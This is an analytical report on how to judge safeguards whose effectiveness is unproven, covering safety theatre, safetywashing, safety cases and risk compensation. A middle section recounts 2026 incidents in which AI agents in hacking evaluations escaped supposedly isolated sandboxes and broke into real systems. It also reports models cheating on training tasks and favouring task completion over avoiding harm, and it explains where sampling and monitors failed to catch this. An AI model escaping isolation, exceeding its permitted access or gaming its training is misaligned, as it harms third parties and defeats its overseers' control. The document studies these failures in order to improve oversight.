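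A company can have good financial reasons for this pattern. Suppose an AI developer can spend $2 million on safety documents that prevent no harm but win a contract that brings in $5 million before that expense. The same money could instead pay for better isolation of its experiments, which would prevent $10 million of expected harm, only $1 million of which would fall on the company. The company would then make a net $3 million from the documents but lose a net $1 million on the isolation. In Menger's terms, the documents are a true good for a company that needs customers but an imaginary good for anyone who thinks they prevent accidents.

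Inspectors can add to the pressure, because confirming that a company has a risk register is easier than finding out whether the register has prevented an injury. Provan and Rae (2020), in *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, discussed this problem in relation to Australian workplace inspectors, who influence frontline work indirectly when they regulate management systems.

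### How AI companies' safety claims became acceptable

In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) similarly argue that companies' safety claims about the large language models behind chatbots became acceptable mainly because of the practices companies built around their safety tools, and less because of what the tools could do.

These tools are alignment training and red teaming. In the usual form of alignment training, people write good answers to sample requests and rank alternative answers from best to worst. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings. The chatbot then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the chatbot to earn higher scores. Red teams look for requests that still produce harmful answers, and developers use those findings to train the chatbot again.

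Spelda and Stritecky see this training as a way to adapt a model to a product, not as a guarantee of safety. The people who rank answers make mistakes, the reward model may draw the wrong lessons from their rankings, and nobody can list every harmful thing a general-purpose model could do. Red teaming cannot close the gap, for a reason familiar from ordinary software. A program that makes 60 yes-or-no choices in a row has

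2⁶⁰ ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁸

possible paths. Testing a million of them a second would take about 36,500 years, so testers have to infer the program's reliability from a tiny sample. The same is true of a chatbot's possible conversations.

In this account, companies had tools but no guarantees, and they filled the gap with routines and announcements. They tacitly acknowledged the limits of their methods and promised research programmes to address them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI then featured red teaming as a way to identify harmful capabilities. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that the companies' practice had led the government to accept alignment training and red teaming as sufficient. The government rescinded the order in January 2025.

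Their case against guarantees is strong, but a tool can prevent much of a harm without guaranteeing anything, and they cite evidence that filters can make a model harder to attack. Their explanation of why people accepted the claims has less support, because it depends mostly on company announcements and one executive order. Officials may have chosen red teaming because it was the best test available, and requiring a test is different from calling it sufficient. Researchers could test the explanation by describing the same safety routines to different groups of people, telling some that the results were good and others that they were poor. If the results made little difference to whether people accepted the company's claims, people would be accepting them mostly because of the routines.

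Red teaming isn't always probatively blind either. When a team finds a weakness and the company retrains the model, the exercise has changed both a belief about the model and the model itself. False assurance is more likely after the last round, when the team finds nothing new and the company announces that experts have tested the model. Spelda and Stritecky cite a 2024 study by Feffer and colleagues, which found that red teaming was loosely defined and could become "security theater". Spelda and Stritecky suggest building small models for specific tasks, partly because testers would have a much narrower range of behaviour to test.

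### Safetywashing

A company can also gain credit for safety by making a more capable model. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains. They compared dozens of models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for safety and for general ability. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general ability and with the amount of computing used in training.

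The square of a correlation is the share of the differences in one score that a straight-line relationship with the other can account for. If a safety benchmark had a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, that share would be

0.9² = 81%

A company that trained a larger model could then expect a better safety score without doing any safety work. The improvement might still be real, since a more capable model may give fewer wrong answers about medicines. But the added ability could also make the model better at breaking into computers, which the benchmark would not show. Ren and colleagues proposed that safety research aim at goals that researchers can measure separately from general ability.

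Two years later, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, still complain that many approaches to AI safety "confuse safety and improving functionality". Drawing on the study of past disasters, they argue that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, so a good score for a model cannot establish that the whole system is safe, including the people and organisations that use it. They also describe some audits and documentation as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", because nobody has considered how these lead to safe outcomes. But they measured no benchmarks, so their essay doesn't show whether the correlations Ren and colleagues found have become weaker or stronger.

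### Safety cases and paper safety

A safety case sets out the reasons for thinking a system safe enough for a particular use, together with the evidence behind those reasons. It is meant to connect separate results to a conclusion about the whole system. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed. AI researchers have become more interested in them since 2024, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks.

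Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help anyone carry out a new kind of cyberattack, and its evidence is that the model failed a set of hacking tests. The developer also has to argue that a dangerous model would have passed the tests, and that the testers gave this one a fair chance to succeed. If either argument is weak, the failures show very little. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises one published outline for AI safety cases because the outline supports such a claim directly with evidence and leaves out the argument.

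One concern is that AI safety cases could become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer already thinks. Rae and Alexander describe a military example. Before a British Nimrod aircraft crashed in Afghanistan, analysts had prepared a safety case for the type, which was already in service. They assumed it was safe and concentrated on demonstrating this. The official review later treated the safety case as a missed chance to assess an old and heavily modified aircraft.

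Feakins and colleagues object most to the timing of AI safety cases. In other industries, engineers develop the safety case from the first designs until the system goes out of use. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions at each stage, and a successful test is only part of the argument that it is safe. Many AI safety cases start much later, with the developer arguing that a finished model is safe to release because no dangerous behaviour was found. Feakins and colleagues argue that the record of safety cases in other industries, which AI researchers cite to justify using them, is irrelevant if the researchers leave out the methods behind it.

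The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects more fundamentally that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", and argues that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. People who have to defend a conclusion could, for example, stop looking for facts against it. Feakins and colleagues see Greenblatt's objection as a criticism of how AI researchers use safety cases, since making a good one would itself involve gathering evidence about risks throughout development.

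Researchers who develop AI safety cases had addressed some of these points. Clymer and colleagues deliberately limit their framework to decisions about deployment, but note that developers could adapt it to decisions about further training. Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the rest of a system's life, and admit that it is largely unclear what safety cases for the most advanced AI would look like. Hilton and colleagues include risk assessment and practical steps during development, and list open problems. Feakins and colleagues find this treatment too thin, but accept that these researchers use rigorous tests and are not trying to produce confirmatory documents.

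The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a safety case should cover. The argument for broader cases is mainly theoretical, and such cases would take longer to write and check. A company could learn something about its own safety cases by counting how often they have changed a design or delayed a release, as Rae and Alexander suggest for safety activities in general. If one system in five had a serious problem that a good safety case would expose, a company with good safety cases would approve ten systems in a row only about 11% of the time. A company with such a record should ask whether its systems are unusually safe or its safety cases are missing serious problems.

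### What OpenAI had checked before the Hugging Face breach

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that AI agents they had believed to be isolated had reached real computer systems. The agents were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations, which test a model's capabilities by having it try to break into a practice target. Developers switch off some safeguards for these tests to measure the model's full ability, so isolation matters more than usual.

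Before judging an activity probatively blind, Rae and Alexander rule out other explanations: nobody carried out the activity, nobody expected it to reveal anything, people learned of the danger but failed to act, or the activity had nothing to do with the accident.

OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes whose controls were supposed to prevent unauthorised internet access. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July.

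According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox. This testing was meant to provide information about safety, and it left OpenAI believing that the sandbox was isolated. Whether the testing was probatively blind depends on whether it gave OpenAI more confidence than it justified, since even a competent test can miss something. OpenAI was running the evaluation to find out how good the agents were at breaking into systems, so even if the sandbox had held every earlier model, that would have been limited evidence that it could hold a more capable one.

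OpenAI already used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but did not run them on these evaluations. A monitor that only watched the agents and alerted staff would not necessarily have lowered their scores, though it makes sense to switch off a filter that blocks hacking when the aim is to measure hacking.

These tests also lacked other safeguards. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in such an evaluation. That reduction would apply only where the company used these safeguards.

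The warning signs are harder to classify. In late May an internal team noticed unauthorised communication by an agent and forbidden internet access. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July an investigation found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

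The staff on 27 June may have understood the danger and failed to act, or they may have thought strange behaviour was normal in a hacking test. Only the second would be probative blindness. Rae and Alexander's method would point to the second explanation, because it assumes people acted reasonably on what they believed. That assumption makes accidents easier to study, but it isn't evidence of what these staff thought.

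There is better evidence that knowledge did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know how significant the agents' communication was, although colleagues had seen some of it weeks earlier. Similarly, during Columbia's last flight, engineers assessing the damage asked for outside images of the shuttle, but their request was not passed on, and less of their doubt was conveyed as their findings moved up to management.

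Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some should have led to an earlier response. Signs are easier to recognise once people know what followed, and a developer that stopped every evaluation in which an agent behaved oddly might never finish one. But by 5 July OpenAI had evidence of a serious compromise, not just odd behaviour.

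OpenAI also asked two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited their analysis to events between 7 and 13 July. The signs in May and June came before that period, so outsiders have to rely more on OpenAI's own account to judge how it responded to them.

### What Anthropic had not checked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own evaluations. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but the test environments, which an outside partner had built, were connected to the internet by mistake.

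Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It lists a process for verifying that a sandbox is sealed among the further layers the company needed. In Rae and Alexander's terms, the missing verification was an activity that nobody performed, not a case of probative blindness. No adequate test had taken place, so the belief that the sandbox was isolated had not come from a misleading test.

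Anthropic did monitor some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it had automated systems review only a sample of the records afterwards. Suppose that the reviewers had examined a random 10% of records and could recognise an intrusion whenever they saw one. The incidents that Anthropic has now found involved seven runs, so the chance of catching at least one would have been

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%

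With a 1% sample, the chance would have been about 7%. A clean sample would have been weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

A letter from Rep. Casar's office to Anthropic points out that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that the company's review began two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records but missed some evaluations with internet access. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, which had gone undetected for longer. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

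Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly treated the internet as part of a simulation. A closer study found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic had learned a great deal from the July search, but drew a firmer conclusion than the evidence supported. It now says that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on the model's own statements.

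Anthropic's tests before release are a better candidate for probative blindness. They were meant to reveal dangerous tendencies but gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The tests had revealed milder forms of the same behaviour, but if Anthropic treated those as the worst it could expect, it was overconfident.

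During training at Anthropic, automated monitors flagged some tasks as flawed, for instance because a model could cheat on them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed these flags as false alarms, so the flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The reviewers blamed the test for a bad result, as people did with the cement tests on Deepwater Horizon.

At other times, Anthropic's safety work changed its decisions. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training after noticing signs of cheating. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the tasks, and put the flagged ones back only after fixing them. An organisation can therefore learn from one safety activity and overlook warnings from another in the same year.

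People can also believe a safeguard is in place when it is not. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, ending in April 2026, when classifiers that guard against help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. A regular check that the classifiers were running could have revealed it.

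### Whether the new checks can find problems

Both companies have since added checks. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule reverses the burden of proof that NASA's managers placed on the Columbia engineers. If responders had followed such a rule on 27 June, they would have had to justify letting the run continue.

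Anthropic built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape from a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that the exercise has a solution. Before they begin, it asks them to have the model itself look for a way out, under close supervision and without internet access. This last check will probably be informative, because it uses the model the sandbox will have to hold and because the people running it are trying to make the sandbox fail.

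The companies' evidence for their new monitors comes largely from the incidents that prompted them. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But during the investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A monitor adjusted to recognise a past incident should do well on that incident, but may do worse on a new one.

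Anthropic's results are more mixed. Its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents it tested, but one of its new monitors for reviewing records afterwards would have missed the most worrying incident, because it treated the environment as simulated on the basis of the model's written reasoning. A reviewer who saw only that monitor's clean result would have had no reason to look further.

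Either company could test its checks by planting faults, as an overseer could with an auditor, instead of waiting for another accident. For example, it could occasionally leave a sandbox open on purpose, connected only to a simulated internet, and record whether anyone noticed before the evaluation began.

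## When it is reasonable to value an unproven safeguard

People have to decide what an untested safeguard is worth to them until someone plants faults or runs some other informative test. Those who value one usually argue that it might work, that it adds a layer to other defences, that it can do no harm, or that it reassures people.

### It might work

The argument from expected value runs like this:

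1. There is a realistic chance that the safeguard prevents harm.
2. That chance, multiplied by the harm it would prevent, comes to more than the safeguard costs.
3. Adopting it makes nothing else worse.
4. So an organisation that wants the lowest average loss should adopt it without waiting for proof.

The firm in the earlier example expects to lose $100,000 a year through its chatbot and gives a $30,000 filter an even chance of preventing 80% of that loss. Buying the filter untested gains the firm $10,000 on average. If a perfect test came first and the firm bought the filter only if it worked, the average gain would be $25,000 before paying for the test, so the test is worth up to $15,000.

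What a test is worth depends on how confident the firm already is. If q is the probability that the filter works, buying it untested pays once q is above 37.5%. A perfect test is then worth

(1 − q) × $30,000 if q is above 37.5%

q × $50,000 if q is below 37.5%

The test can keep a confident firm from wasting $30,000 on a useless filter, or a doubtful firm from passing up one that would gain it $50,000. It is worth most, $18,750, to a firm that sees a 37.5% chance that the filter works and so has no reason to prefer buying it or going without. To a firm that is 90% sure the filter works, the test is worth only $3,000.

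Real tests make mistakes, which lowers their value. For the firm that gives the filter an even chance, the figures are:

| Working filters that pass | Useless filters that pass | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $15,000 |
| 90% | 20% | $9,500 |
| 98% | 90% | $1,000 |
| 100% | 100% | $0 |

With the 90% and 20% test, for example, the firm buys only if the filter passes, so its average gain is

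0.5 × 0.9 × $50,000 − 0.5 × 0.2 × $30,000 = $19,500

which is $9,500 more than it gains by buying untested. A test that nearly every filter passes is worth almost nothing, however expensive it is to run.

Tests also take time. Suppose a perfect test takes three months and the firm can pay for the filter by the month. Not counting the cost of the test, the firm gains an average of $18,750 in the first year if it waits for the result, and $21,250 if it uses the filter during the test and cancels after a bad result. A firm can often rely on a safeguard while testing it, as long as its contract lets it cancel.

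The weak point of the argument is the probability. Someone who can make up both the chance and the size of the loss can justify almost any purchase. If a firm imagines a 1% yearly chance of a billion-dollar disaster, its expected loss is $10 million, and a filter with a 1% chance of preventing 80% of that seems worth $80,000. But the same calculation would support buying a lucky charm if the firm gave the charm a 1% chance of preventing the loss too.

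A defender can reply that the probability should come from past test results. If independent testers had examined 20 filters of the same type and found that six worked, 30% would be a sensible starting point. At 30%, the firm shouldn't buy the filter untested, but should be willing to pay up to $15,000 for a perfect test. Without such results, a very small probability of a very large benefit is a reason to look for evidence before spending much on the filter.

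An untested safeguard can be well worth adding to something people will do anyway and still be a bad reason to start doing it, even when the estimated probability that it works is well supported. Suppose a second firm, with the same filter and the same expected losses, has not launched its chatbot yet. The chatbot would earn $60,000 a year before the cost of any harm. Without the filter, the firm would lose $40,000. With it, the firm would gain $10,000 if the filter worked and lose $70,000 if it didn't, an average loss of $30,000. The filter improves the average result by $10,000, just as it does for the first firm, but the second firm should not launch because it would still lose money on average.

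In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out that their new models might help someone make biological weapons. As a precaution, the companies adopted stronger security, controls on use and real-time monitoring. Given that they were releasing the models, expected value strongly favours such measures, even if each has only a moderate chance of working. Judging whether the measures made the releases acceptable takes better evidence, because it depends on how much they reduce the danger.

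### It adds another layer

Defence in depth offers a reason to value a safeguard that is known to be imperfect:

1. Every safeguard misses some harm.
2. Different safeguards miss different harm.
3. So an additional safeguard will stop some of what the others let through, and is worth having if it costs less than that harm.

Suppose that three layers each stop 70% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets through all three is

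0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

If they all fail on the same attacks, 30% get through, and the second and third layers add nothing.

Bengio and colleagues compare layered safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where the holes are each layer's flaws. They describe layers in training, in the product and in monitoring after release, with society's ability to recover from harm as the last layer. They think layering can offer much stronger protection than any single technique, though this depends on the layers having different flaws.

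A few shared holes do a lot of damage. Suppose that one attack in ten beats every layer and that failures on the other attacks are independent. Each layer still stops 70% overall, so it misses 22.2% of those other attacks. The share that gets through all three layers is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222³ ≈ 11%

which is four times the figure for full independence. A fourth layer of the same kind would lower it only to 10.2%. Beyond this point, the firm would gain more by finding out what the one attack in ten has in common.

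Experience with ordinary software suggests that independence is hard to achieve. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers or teams, working separately, each wrote a program to the same specification. In a million tests, several programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Different people get the same parts of a problem wrong because those parts are harder.

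In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, the human testers refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, but they refused six. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

Attackers make the problem worse because they look for the shared holes. In 2025 Ian McKenzie and colleagues tested a model with one filter on requests and another on replies. On a set of requests for catastrophic misuse, the filters stopped every ordinary attack. When the researchers built an attack in stages, each aimed at one layer, it succeeded 71% of the time. A buyer who saw only the first result would have greatly overestimated the protection.

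Some actions remove several layers at once. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose internal parameters are public, can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. Researchers have tried to make such models resist harmful changes by training them to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues cite research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples reversed the unlearning. They also describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers trained them to write insecure code, so one change can weaken protection against several kinds of harm.

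Extra layers can still be worth adding. In the example with shared holes, 11% is still much better than the 30% that a single layer lets through. A layer is worth adding if it stops enough of what the others miss, and a firm can measure this by running the same attacks against each layer separately. If each of two layers misses 30 attacks out of 100 and their failures are independent, about nine attacks should get past both. If 25 get past both, the second layer stops only five of the 30 that the first one misses. For a firm whose first layer has cut its expected loss from $100,000 to $30,000, that second layer would save about $5,000 a year, compared with $21,000 if the failures were independent.

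Layered safeguards are more likely to have different weaknesses if they work in different ways. Two filters built from the same language model may well share weaknesses, but a filter and a rule that bars an agent from deleting files probably share fewer. The case for layering is also stronger for accidents than for attacks, because a customer who gets past one safeguard by accident isn't trying to get past the next.

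### It can do no harm

People often support a cheap safeguard without claiming that it works. Their argument is that even a useless one leaves everybody where they were:

1. The safeguard causes no harm by itself.
2. People behave the same with it as they would without it.
3. It doesn't take the place of anything better.
4. So adopting it can only help.

The main challenge is to the claim that people behave the same. Hedlund, in a lecture published in 2000, describes risk compensation as the hypothesis that people "use up" additional safety through riskier actions. Suppose that a filter cuts the harm per conversation by 20%, but that people who feel protected have 30% more conversations. Total harm is then

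0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04

times what it was, an increase of 4%. Any growth in use above 25% would cancel the filter's benefit. The extra conversations may be useful, so the users could still be better off, but strangers who suffer from the harm would not be.

The best-known evidence comes from cars. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman examined the safety equipment that American regulators had required since the 1960s, such as seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without it. Peltzman compared actual deaths with a projection from the years before regulation, and concluded that the equipment had not reduced them. Drivers seemed somewhat safer, but more pedestrians died and more accidents damaged property.

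*Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) explains the economics behind this. A driver trades safety against other things she wants, such as arriving sooner. A seat belt makes speed less dangerous, so she drives faster. She may use up only part of the extra safety and still be safer than before. Peltzman's theory doesn't predict how much she will use up. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further, claiming that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they are back at it, which he called risk homeostasis. If he were right, no safeguard could have a lasting effect unless it changed the target.

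Later studies mostly contradict Peltzman's finding that drivers cancelled out the whole benefit. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited other research in which seat belts and safer designs substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the equipment's direct effect appeared to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no compensation.

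According to Vrolix, Garbacz himself later found signs of compensation in seat belt data from New Zealand and the United States. Harvey and Durbin estimated that after Britain made seat belts compulsory in 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists, though they did not rule out other causes. Evans and Graham estimated that American seat belt laws cut deaths among people in cars by about 8%, and so rejected risk homeostasis, but they too found some increase in deaths among people outside cars. In Newfoundland, by contrast, belt use among drivers rose from 16% to 77% after a new law, and they drove no more dangerously than drivers in Nova Scotia, which had no such law.

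Evidence on risk compensation from helmets and masks is just as mixed. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), people wore an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those with the helmet took more risks in a laboratory task, although it could not protect them from anything there. But *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of earlier meta-analyses, describes crash data in which adjusting for possible risk compensation barely changed the estimated benefit of helmets.

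*Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against compensation. In ten of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone who wore a mask. In five of six field experiments, they kept the same distance or more. One laboratory study may help reconcile some of these results. Its participants kept farther than normal from people without masks but came no closer than normal to people with them, so a simple comparison of the two groups would have looked like compensation.

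These findings are strong evidence against the claim that people always cancel out added safety by taking more risks, but smaller effects are still possible in particular settings. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* similarly distinguishes compensation from homeostasis, and concludes that compensation for masks is at best partial.

Hedlund suggested four conditions that make compensation more likely, which Vrolix summarises:

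- Visibility: people notice the safeguard.
- Effect: it changes how the activity feels or how risky it seems.
- Motivation: people have something to gain by behaving differently.
- Control: they are free to behave differently.

A filter that runs silently on the maker's computers fails the visibility condition for most users, so they are unlikely to compensate for it. But the manager who bought the filter knows about it, can save money by watching the chatbot less, and is free to do so. An automated check on a coding agent's commands seems to meet all four conditions for the developer who uses it: she sees that it is on, feels safer, saves time by looking away, and can look away whenever she likes. These predictions come from research on roads and would need to be tested on AI.

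There is less evidence on AI itself, and most of it is indirect. In *The Mirage of Safety*, Abouzahra (2026) proposes an "AI Guard-Down Effect", in which people treat an AI system's interpretation of a message as a signal that all is well, so they stop checking and take threats less seriously. The idea is plausible, but the paper reports no results. It offers a theory and a plan for experiments on behavior such as sorting messages and sharing sensitive data.

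Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, ran experiments with students who earned money by inflating a balloon on a screen and lost it if the balloon burst. Automation made the students more cautious. When a computer did the pumping, they stopped after 14.8 pumps on average, compared with 17.0 by hand, counting only balloons that didn't burst. In another experiment, students had help from a decision aid and took more risk when it was more reliable, which could be a sensible response to better advice. Neither result shows what people do when they believe in a safeguard that might not work.

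Defenders of an easily adopted safeguard could argue that it still does some good because people usually offset only part of its benefit by taking more risks, but this argument is stronger for proven safeguards than for unproven ones. A seat belt roughly halves a front-seat occupant's chance of dying in a crash, and it would take a great deal of reckless driving to cancel that. But people respond to the protection they think they have, so they may take more risks even when a safeguard is useless and has no direct benefit to offset them.

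The reply can still succeed if the safeguard has a good enough chance of working. Suppose that a filter would cut harm by 20% if it worked, and that people use the chatbot 5% more because they believe in it. With a working filter, total harm falls to 84% of what it was, and with a useless one it rises to 105%. If q is the probability that the filter works, average harm falls when

(1 − 0.2q) × 1.05 < 1, so q > 24%

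If the safeguard has an even chance of working, average harm falls by about 5.5%. If use grew by 15% instead, the chance of the safeguard working would have to exceed 65% for average harm to fall. The claim that "it can do no harm" then becomes the expected-value argument again, with people's reactions counted among the safeguard's downsides.

### When a weak measure displaces a better one

A safeguard can also leave people worse off if it takes the place of a better one, even when nobody does anything riskier. People who say that a measure can do no harm are usually comparing it with doing nothing. Suppose the firm has $30,000 to spend. The untested filter would prevent $40,000 of harm on average, but a part-time reviewer for the same money would prevent $55,000. Buying the filter is better than doing nothing, but it leaves the firm $15,000 worse off than hiring the reviewer would.

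One safety measure can displace another even when they don't compete for money. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used location data from mobile devices to compare American states and counties before and after they ordered people to wear masks. People subject to an order spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home on average and went to restaurants more. They appear to have exchanged one protection for another, and Yan and colleagues could not tell whether the virus spread more or less as a result.

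People's attention can shift in the same way. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional programmers for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) and watched them write code with an AI assistant. The programmers thought about security mainly when they reviewed the finished code, and by then they were often short of time. None of them mentioned security in their first request to the assistant, even though some had just explained the relevant dangers in the interview. The assistant was not a safeguard, and a study of 15 people with no comparison group cannot show how much security suffered. But it illustrates how people can come to rely on a final check instead of taking care while they work, without ever deciding to.

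*Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* raises a similar worry about search engines that look for signs of illness in people's searches. Users might assume that the system will warn them if something is wrong, and put off seeing a doctor. Yet in research that the article cites, only about 16% of users had searched for their symptoms before their diagnosis, so the system would have had nothing to examine for the rest. The article has no data on whether people would put off care. It suggests that such a service tell users when it cannot screen them.

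A new safeguard does not always displace existing precautions. In most of the field experiments on masks, people kept at least as much distance as before, and a company that buys one safeguard may start to take others more seriously. A buyer can also prevent some displacement by keeping every existing precaution until a test has shown that the new safeguard does the same job. This makes the new safeguard more expensive, because it no longer saves any labour. A firm that can justify the purchase only by dismissing its reviewers is relying on the safeguard, and it needs much better evidence than a firm that adds the safeguard to its existing precautions.

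### It reassures people

The last argument does not require the safeguard to prevent anything:

1. Fear is itself a harm, because it makes people unhappy and keeps them from useful things.
2. The safeguard reduces their fear.
3. They were more afraid than the danger warranted, and they don't become careless.
4. So the safeguard is worth something even if it has no effect on the danger.

The security writer Bruce Schneier uses the term "security theatre" for measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. He has mostly criticised such measures. One of his examples is the guard in an office lobby who looks at every visitor's photo ID. Few people could say what this prevents, since someone with bad intentions can have photo ID too. Such checks cost money and take time, and people who feel safe may not ask for anything better.

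In a 2007 essay, *In Praise of Security Theater*, Schneier defended some security theatre. He had noticed that newborns in a hospital wore electronic bracelets that set off an alarm if anyone carried them out of the ward. He put the risk of abduction at about one in 375,000 and thought the bracelets were mainly there to reassure parents. New parents often fear abduction far more than that figure warrants, so a cheap bracelet can bring their fear closer to the actual risk. He made a similar case for the tamper-resistant packaging introduced after someone poisoned Tylenol painkillers in 1982. A determined poisoner could get around it, but it helped frightened shoppers to buy medicine again. Schneier also warned that too much theatre makes people feel safer than they are.

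Road safety research has a stricter version of this idea. In Klebelsberg's model, as Vrolix describes it, safety improves when actual protection increases more than the feeling of protection, and worsens when the reverse happens. Better visibility at a junction, for example, can lead drivers to go so much faster that accidents increase. Pure theatre increases only the feeling of protection, so in this model it always makes people less safe. This objection doesn't apply to the hospital bracelet, because the parents' extra fear did little to protect the baby, whereas a driver's fear at a junction makes her slow down, so removing it is dangerous.

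Anyone applying Schneier's defence to AI therefore has to show that people are more afraid than they should be, and that their fear isn't protecting them. The hospital had a count of abductions. A travel insurer could count how often its chatbot gives wrong advice about lost luggage, and might find that its customers worry too much. Rare and severe harms often have no such count, so nobody can say whether a nervous user is overestimating the danger. Her nervousness may also protect her by making her check the chatbot's medical advice.

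Fear can be useful in another way, since worried customers and voters press companies for real protection. A reassuring but useless safeguard relieves that pressure. It is fair to object that people shouldn't have to stay frightened for the sake of future reforms, but that is no reason to prefer a useless safeguard to the truth. If the danger is small, the company can publish figures that show this. The figures would reassure people without misleading them, and the reassurance wouldn't end when someone discovered that the safeguard did nothing.

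It also matters whose fear the safeguard relieves. In the hospital, the parents feel the relief and would suffer terribly if the bracelet failed, so they have good reason to care whether it works. When a firm buys a chatbot filter, its managers may feel the relief while its customers would bear most of the harm if the filter failed. The managers' relief is a real benefit, but customers are at greater risk if the firm then watches the chatbot less closely.

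Suppose 20,000 customers each value the peace of mind they get from the firm's useless filter at $2 a year. Their reassurance is worth $40,000, and the filter's price is $30,000. But if some of them stop checking the chatbot's answers and suffer $15,000 of extra harm, the filter costs $5,000 more than it is worth. If it reassures only the firm's five managers, each would have to value that peace of mind at $6,000 a year to cover the price.

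### The conditions for each argument

A buyer can meet some of the necessary conditions herself, for example by keeping existing precautions or signing a contract she can cancel. Others depend on the danger or on how people behave.

| Argument | When it holds |
|---|---|
| It might work | The probability comes from a record of similar safeguards. The expected benefit exceeds the price and the cost of any change in behaviour. The activity would go ahead anyway, or would be acceptable even after allowing for the chance that the safeguard fails. |
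| It adds another layer | The safeguard stops enough of what the existing layers miss to justify its price. Someone has checked this with the same attacks on each layer, including attacks aimed at the whole system. |
| It can do no harm | People don't notice the safeguard, gain nothing by taking more risk, or are not free to do so. Existing precautions stay in place, and there is no better use for the money and attention. |
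| It reassures people | Someone has measured the danger and found it smaller than people fear. Their fear was not protecting them. Those who feel reassured also bear the risk, and would still want the safeguard if they knew what it did. |
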